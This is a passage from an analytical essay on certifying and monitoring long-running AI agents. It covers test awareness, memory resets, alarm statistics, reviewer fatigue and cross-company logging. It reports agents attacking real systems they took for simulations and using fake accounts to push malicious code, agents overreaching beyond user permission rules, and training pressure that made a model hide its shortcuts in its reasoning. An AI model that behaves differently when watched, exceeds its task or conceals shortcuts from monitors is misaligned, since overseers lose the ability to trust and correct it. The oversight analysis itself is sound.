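A vendor whose agent misbehaves in an examination might say that the agent knew it was in a simulation and would never do the same in real use. These incidents make that excuse much harder to accept, because the models involved mistook real systems for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the setting was simulated. An examiner who also worries about test awareness should give bad results close to full weight and good results rather less.

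The incidents also offer some support for short tests. Nine failures in 43 runs is a high rate, and an examiner who ran the same test ten times would have had about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. The simulated replays also reproduced the behaviour, which did not require a group of agents or a month of memory.

Noticing the failure was harder. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August. In its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, it had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity. Every calculation above starts from a count of clean hours, and an examiner who had recorded the January run as clean would have had that count wrong for seven months.

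Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. This is a problem for certifiers, because the two organisations probably know as much about these models as anyone, and they can't agree on whether the better results show that the models are safer.

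### Stress tests and replayed work

One reply from people who favour short tests is that examiners can make a test harder instead of longer. They can give an agent misleading notes, contradictory instructions, a nearly full memory or a tool that fails halfway through, and see in an afternoon problems that might otherwise take weeks to appear.

Stress testing finds faults quickly, but it doesn't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the agent will meet such conditions in use. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software as much more an aid to debugging than a way to measure reliability. An engineer can load a bridge well beyond its normal traffic, because a bridge that holds a heavy load will also hold a lighter one. Software has no single quantity that works like weight. Even the number of notes an agent has stored may not work this way, since the long coding sessions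 suggest that a longer history sometimes helps. Stress tests also need skilled people to design them, and they may fail an agent for mishandling a situation it would never have faced.

Replaying real work is more promising. A company can take several months of past cases, feed them to the agent in their original order, and let it build up notes as it goes. The agent then accumulates months of experience in a short time, from cases that are about as representative as test cases can be. It may also be less likely to recognize real cases as a test.

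How much time this saves depends on the job. Butler and Finelli show that slow systems are far easier to test than fast ones. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs more than a million years to demonstrate their one-in-a-billion target, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. Likewise, a purchasing agent that places 20 orders a week makes about 260 in three months, and at five minutes an order it could finish them in 22 hours. An insurer's agents that settle 500 claims a day have 45,000 to settle in the same period. At a minute each, that takes a month, and running copies in parallel doesn't help because each claim has to follow the notes from the one before.

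The main drawback of a replay is that it's less realistic, because the supplier's recorded replies don't cover questions that nobody asked at the time. The tester can have another model play the supplier, but then the result depends on how well that model plays the part. The company also has to put customers' private details into a test system, or alter them and risk making the cases look artificial. Somebody also has to judge the results. If reviewing one order takes ten minutes, 260 orders take about 43 hours, roughly twice as long as the replay.

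### Unannounced checks in use

A company could test its agents during normal operation, much as shops use mystery shoppers. An insurer, for example, might slip ten invented claims a week into its ordinary queue. The agent would have its real notes and workload, and if the claims were convincing, nothing would indicate that it was being tested. This is the most direct way to address test awareness, and it keeps producing evidence months into the agent's operation.

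Checking ten claims a week covers 520 in a year. If the agent handles all of them correctly, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than about 0.6% of claims like those. Gathering that evidence takes a year, and the agent may have changed by then. Such checks can help keep a certificate valid, but they come too late to help an examiner decide whether to issue one.

Unannounced checks also carry a risk that ordinary tests avoid, because the agent's actions have real effects. If the test uses an invented insurance claim for a damaged ceiling, someone has to stop the payment before the money leaves and make sure no builder is sent to do the repair. It would be irresponsible to check in this way whether an agent will attack other people's computers, because, as the AISI case shows, a test with real connections can reach people who never agreed to take part. So unannounced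 checks suit mistakes that are easy to reverse, and the most dangerous behaviour has to be tested in the laboratory, where the agent is most likely to recognise a test.

### Turning one long run into many short ones

The last reply changes the agent instead of the test. If its owner clears its memory every eight hours, the agent never accumulates more than eight hours of memory, and an examiner can watch that whole period in one working day. The 30,000 hours from 42 copies become 3,750 complete periods. They are good evidence about month two, because the agent starts each period in the same condition as it did in month one.

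Clearing the agent's memory seems the best of the four replies where the job allows it. It restores the constant failure rate, an assumption that fails when the agent keeps its memory. Ordinary mistakes still add up, however often the memory is cleared. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Model updates, new attacks and changes in the workload also still make old evidence out of date.

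Clearing the memory also has to be complete. Many agents already replace a long history with a summary, but *ContextEcho* found that this did not reliably undo the drift it measured. Rath tested a scheme that sends work to more stable agents and resets drifting ones to their original instructions. It reduced drift by 63%, but only in the same simulation. Information can also survive outside the agent. A purchasing agent that has been reset gets part of its memory back when it reads yesterday's emails. The empty file that led four agents to believe in a non-existent mailing list was in a shared folder, so resetting the agents would not have removed it.

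An agent that forgets everything overnight loses most of what makes a long-running agent attractive. The agent in *Springdrift* was useful because it remembered earlier sessions and could connect an email with a conversation from the week before. Without that memory, an agent has to reread the background each morning, and it can't take on a ten-day negotiation unless some information carries over.

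A compromise is to clear the agent's memory between shifts but keep a small, fixed set of facts. At the end of each shift, the hotel group's purchasing agent could fill in a form with its open orders, the remaining budget and each supplier's delivery times, and software would delete everything else. The examiner could then test new shifts that start with every kind of difficult form, including forms with errors, and the certificate could state how often the memory has to be cleared. The agent would still lose any information the form has no field for, such as the fact that one supplier's towels shrink in the wash.

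## Whether monitoring can see enough and act soon enough

However well examiners test agents, some faults will appear only after the agents start work. Continuous monitoring limits the damage if it reveals the fault and somebody stops the agents soon enough. How well it works depends on how common the fault is, how fast the agents act, and whether the people in charge are still paying attention.

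### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a group of agents normally breaks a rule once in every 1,000 actions. Its operator counts violations in blocks of 10,000 actions, where ten would be normal, and sets an alarm for 19 or more. If violations are independent and average *m* per block, the chance of an alarm is

1 − Σ e⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 18.

At the normal rate (*m* = 10), false alarms occur in about 0.7% of blocks. If the rate doubles (*m* = 20), the alarm sounds in about 62% of blocks.

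How this translates into hours depends on how quickly the agents act. The table compares the insurer's three agents with a group as busy as OpenAI's in the Navier–Stokes run. It counts one action per insurance agent for each of 500 claims a day, and treats each of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's run as an action. The violation rates for both groups are invented.

| | Insurer's three agents | Group as busy as OpenAI's |
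|---|---|---|
| Time to take 10,000 actions | 160 hours | 20 minutes |
| Average time to detect a doubled rate | 11 days | 32 minutes |
| Average time between false alarms | 2.5 years | 45 hours |
| Violations while a manager takes eight hours to respond | 1 | About 490 |

Both groups commit about 32 violations before the average alarm, roughly 16 more than usual. If a person has to stop the group, the large one does far more damage after the alarm. The large group therefore needs a program that stops it automatically, and its operator has to accept a needless stop about every two days.

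Longer blocks make the alarm more reliable. With 40,000 actions and an alarm at 57 violations, false alarms stay at about 0.7% and the operator detects more than 99% of doublings in the violation rate. The busy group would fill such a block in 80 minutes, but the insurer would need almost four weeks.

Real monitors will do worse, because they miss some violations. If a monitor detects only half of them, the operator has to lower the threshold to 12, and the alarm then catches a doubled rate in only 30% of blocks. Violations may also cluster. If they always came in pairs, the original alarm would sound falsely in about 3% of blocks.

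### Failures too rare to count

Counting works well for frequent, minor violations. Suppose instead that the insurer's agents make a ruinous mistake, such as paying every open claim twice, once in every million actions. At 1,500 actions a day, that is about once every 22 months. If the mistake becomes ten times as likely, it will happen every 67 days on average, but about 90% of 10,000-action blocks will still not contain one. The insurer will therefore probably not discover the change until the mistake happens.

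An alarm that sounds after a single event doesn't help much, because the money is already gone. Faster agents don't help either, because the busy group would gather evidence sooner but also reach its first disaster sooner, in a little over three hours at the higher rate.

The operator could instead watch for near misses, such as an agent preparing a second payment for a claim and then cancelling it. This works if near misses are much more common than disasters and have the same causes, but nobody can check that until a few disasters have happened. For mistakes this serious, an enforced limit on total payments protects better than any alarm.

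### Why reviewers stop catching mistakes

Alarms and unusual decisions usually go to a human reviewer. Reid and colleagues describe how agents can overwhelm that reviewer. The number of decisions grows with the number of agents, while the number of reviewers usually doesn't. Reviewers also develop automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated result instead of forming their own view, and after enough approval requests they approve by reflex.

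Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines two systems that send risky actions to a person for approval. One sends five requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and a malicious action late in the queue gets through because the reviewer is by then approving requests out of habit. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments on people. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

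*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from users about agents and their files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only problems, they can't show how often approval works.

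Letting users decide in advance when an agent must ask permission doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this, and 148 actions that exceeded the agent's proper task went ahead under the users' own rules, including 133 that the users had approved when the agent asked. Refusing requests may not be enough either. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

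The best measurements of how reviewers' behavior changes over time come from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. In their last tenth of reviews, they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines than in their first tenth and requested changes half as often. Over the same months, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects.

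Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code got better. The drop in comments fits both explanations, since reviewers have less to say about good code. Approval depended more on how many reviews someone had done than on the date. This is stronger evidence for habituation, because better code should have produced a trend by date. But a reviewer's experience increases over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

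### Testing the reviewers

An operator can tell these explanations apart by planting known mistakes in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the insurer plants 50 wrong decisions over a month and its reviewers catch 40, they detect an estimated 80% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%.

The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch helps estimate how many real mistakes they miss. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors in a month and find 12 real mistakes, the agents probably made about 15. If they find 12 again the next month but catch only 30% of the seeded errors, the agents probably made about 40. A report listing only the 12 mistakes found each month would show no change.

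The estimate is accurate only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers may easily catch a payment of £90,000 for a broken window but miss a summary that leaves out one important sentence. Reid and colleagues suggest also using past cases. The operator has people judge these cases with plenty of time, then puts them into the review queue to see how many problems reviewers miss under a normal workload.

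A certificate could require a minimum detection rate and a maximum workload per reviewer. If the workload exceeded that maximum, the operator would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Other remedies cost less but are less direct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from approving the work. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because those who no longer ask questions are probably approving work without reviewing it.

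### Complete records that explain nothing

Even an attentive reviewer may not understand what the agents did. Suppose the insurer's agents start rejecting burst-pipe claims from one street. The intake agent had flagged as suspicious four claims with invoices from the same builder. The assessment agent then wrote "treat like the earlier ones", meaning those four, and the payment agent shortened that remark to the name of the street. The log contains every message, but no entry explains why an honest neighbour's claim was rejected.

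Reid and colleagues propose a test for this problem. The operator picks some finished jobs, asks reviewers to work out what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened, and measures how often they are right and how long they take. An examiner could run the same test before issuing a certificate. If a reviewer needs two days to explain a decision the agents made in four seconds, the log won't help anyone stop the next decision, though it may still be useful as evidence in court.

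Monitors can sometimes spot a plan in a model's written reasoning before the agent acts on it, but a model may write down one reason and act on another. Agents that work together for a long time may also develop shorthand that people can't follow, and Nugteren warns that future agents may exchange learned numerical representations instead of text. The operator could require a plain-language explanation with each handoff, though it could be as unreliable as the rest of the reasoning.

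### Standards that reward clean logs

In its October 2026 safety report, Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words related to taking shortcuts became 61% less common, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell sharply. A certifier who counted only the mentions would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model.

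Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally put similar pressure on its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). It warns that selecting against observed shortcuts may only hide a model's tendency to take them.

A certification standard could create the same pressure even if nobody intends to deceive. If a certificate lapses after too many logged violations, the vendor will adjust the agent's prompts and training until the violations stop appearing. Some adjustments will improve the agent's behaviour, while others will only change what it writes, and the log won't show which has happened.

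A standard should therefore treat a clean log as weak evidence. It could bar vendors from training agents on the records that monitors read, or on the monitors' scores, as Reid and colleagues recommend. It could also require reviewers to check a sample of outcomes without relying on the log, then calculate what share of the faults they find also appears in the agents' records. If that share falls, the logs are becoming less informative, even if they look cleaner. The standard should penalize a vendor less for a fault that its agents recorded openly than for one that only an outside check revealed.

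### Who can see the system and who can stop it

So far the insurer has controlled all of its agents. The three governance settings differ in who can see the whole system, who can stop it and who can compel others to disclose their records.

| Setting | Can see the whole system | Can stop the whole system | Can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The owner | The owner | The owner, including from suppliers if its contracts allow |
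| Federated governance | The platform or joint body, if members must send it data | The platform or joint body, if the rules allow | The platform or joint body, under the terms of membership |
| Open environments | Nobody | Nobody | Courts and regulators, but only from owners they can identify and reach |

Under singular governance, a certifier can make access to everything a condition of the certificate. If the owner can't provide some of it, for example because the company hosting the model keeps its own logs, the certifier can find that out before issuing it.

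In a federation, each member can watch its own agents perfectly and still miss a pattern across the whole federation. A marketplace might notice 20 sellers raising their prices in step, while each seller sees only its own agent responding sensibly to the market. Reid and colleagues want membership terms to require sellers to share monitoring data with the marketplace. Sellers have to accept those terms before they join, because few will volunteer evidence of an arrangement that makes them money.

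In open environments, the owner of a misbehaving agent may be impossible to find. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody issues them to agents that people run on their own computers. An agent caught cheating could come back under another name. Regulators have legal powers that private companies lack, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip them to supervise agents or intervene.

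### Why separate logs don't combine

Suppose the insurer's payment agent books a repair with a builder's scheduling agent. The insurer cancels, the builder turns up anyway, and both send a bill. The insurer's log shows that it cancelled request 4471 at 14:02, and the builder's log shows that it confirmed job B-93 at 14:04. But if the builder's clock runs three minutes fast, the builder confirmed first. Neither log records that 4471 and B-93 are the same job, and each company has a reason to prefer its own version.

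To join their logs, the companies have to agree before anything goes wrong on a common reference for each job, synchronised clocks and the meaning of words such as "confirmed". Each agent also needs an identity that the other company can trace to a responsible owner. Reid and colleagues also recommend that each company sign its records cryptographically and keep them in a form that reveals later changes, although a signature doesn't prove that a recorded event happened.

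Sharing the full logs would expose customers' private details and make it easier for competitors to collude, because they could read each other's pricing records. Instead, a neutral body could hold the records, or each company could keep its own and release the relevant part after an incident.

Incident reporting is also fragmented. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. When several companies' agents cause harm together, each company reports what it can see in its own logs. Nugteren points out that no authority then receives a full account of the incident, and proposes joint investigations coordinated by the AI Office. Nugteren also wants users and researchers to be able to report suspected incidents, since a pattern across many companies may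 be easier to notice from outside.

Public databases of AI failures are of limited help because they mostly contain failures that made the news. A company that finds and fixes a subtle fault has little reason to tell anyone. A certifier could require companies to report such faults confidentially, including ones that caused no harm, and could then warn other certificate holders without naming the company.

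### The flash crash and trading halts

Financial markets offer a precedent for supervising many automated actors with different owners. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a single sell order set off a chain reaction among trading algorithms, and US share prices fell sharply within minutes before recovering. No individual system malfunctioned, as Nugteren notes, so certifying each algorithm separately might not have prevented the crash.

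US regulators afterwards revised the rules for market-wide trading halts, which pause trading in all shares when a broad index falls far enough in a day. A halt doesn't require knowing which algorithm caused the fall or reading anyone's code. It stops the algorithms from reacting to each other and gives people time to look at what is happening.

That part applies well to an automatic pause in a marketplace for agents. An examiner could test the pause with simulated orders, and the result would still hold even if sellers changed their models every week.

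But share trading has several features that most agents' work lacks. Trades go through known venues, which regulators can order to stop all at once, while agents on the open internet have no common gateway. A share index gives a quick but crude measure of trouble, and nothing comparable exists for the quality of insurance decisions. A short trading halt costs traders money but rarely endangers anyone, whereas pausing the agents that restore a phone network might put people in danger.

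Halts also respond only to sudden changes. If pricing agents slowly settle on high prices, or an insurer's agents reject slightly more valid claims each month, no single day's change will be large enough to trigger a halt. Detecting those cases requires the slower comparisons with a baseline, so a platform would have to run both halts and comparisons.

### Monitoring with delays

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of these criticisms and still reasonably argue that it is worth requiring, because it only has to do better than the periodic tests that a certificate would otherwise rely on. Even a quarterly test that catches every fault leaves faults undetected for six weeks on average. The insurer's alarm detects a doubled violation rate in about 11 days, using the agents' real work.

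Operators can also delay actions that are hard to undo, which gives a slow alarm time to sound. Suppose the insurer holds each payment for two blocks, or just over 13 days. If the violation rate doubles at the start of the first block, the alarm has about an 85% chance of sounding before the first bad payment goes out. A homeowner with a damaged roof may not want to wait that long, but the busy group would get the same protection from a delay of only 40 minutes. Delays therefore cause the least disruption in groups that act too fast for people to supervise.

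Delays can also reduce the burden on reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions can go ahead under automatic rules, so people examine only the few that would be hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues recommend both this kind of sorting and a "clearance period" in which either side can cancel a transaction.

This reply is persuasive for faults that monitoring can detect. A monitor that can't recognise dishonest messages won't do better than a periodic test for them, and holding the messages for a day won't help unless somebody reads them. For rare disasters, a delay helps only if a check during that time is likely to detect the one bad action.

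The operator also has to decide which actions are hard to reverse, and it may misjudge some of them. A customer who believes a rejection may never appeal, and then nobody will reverse it. Yet the insurer would probably delay payments and send rejections immediately, because it can always pay a rejected claim later.
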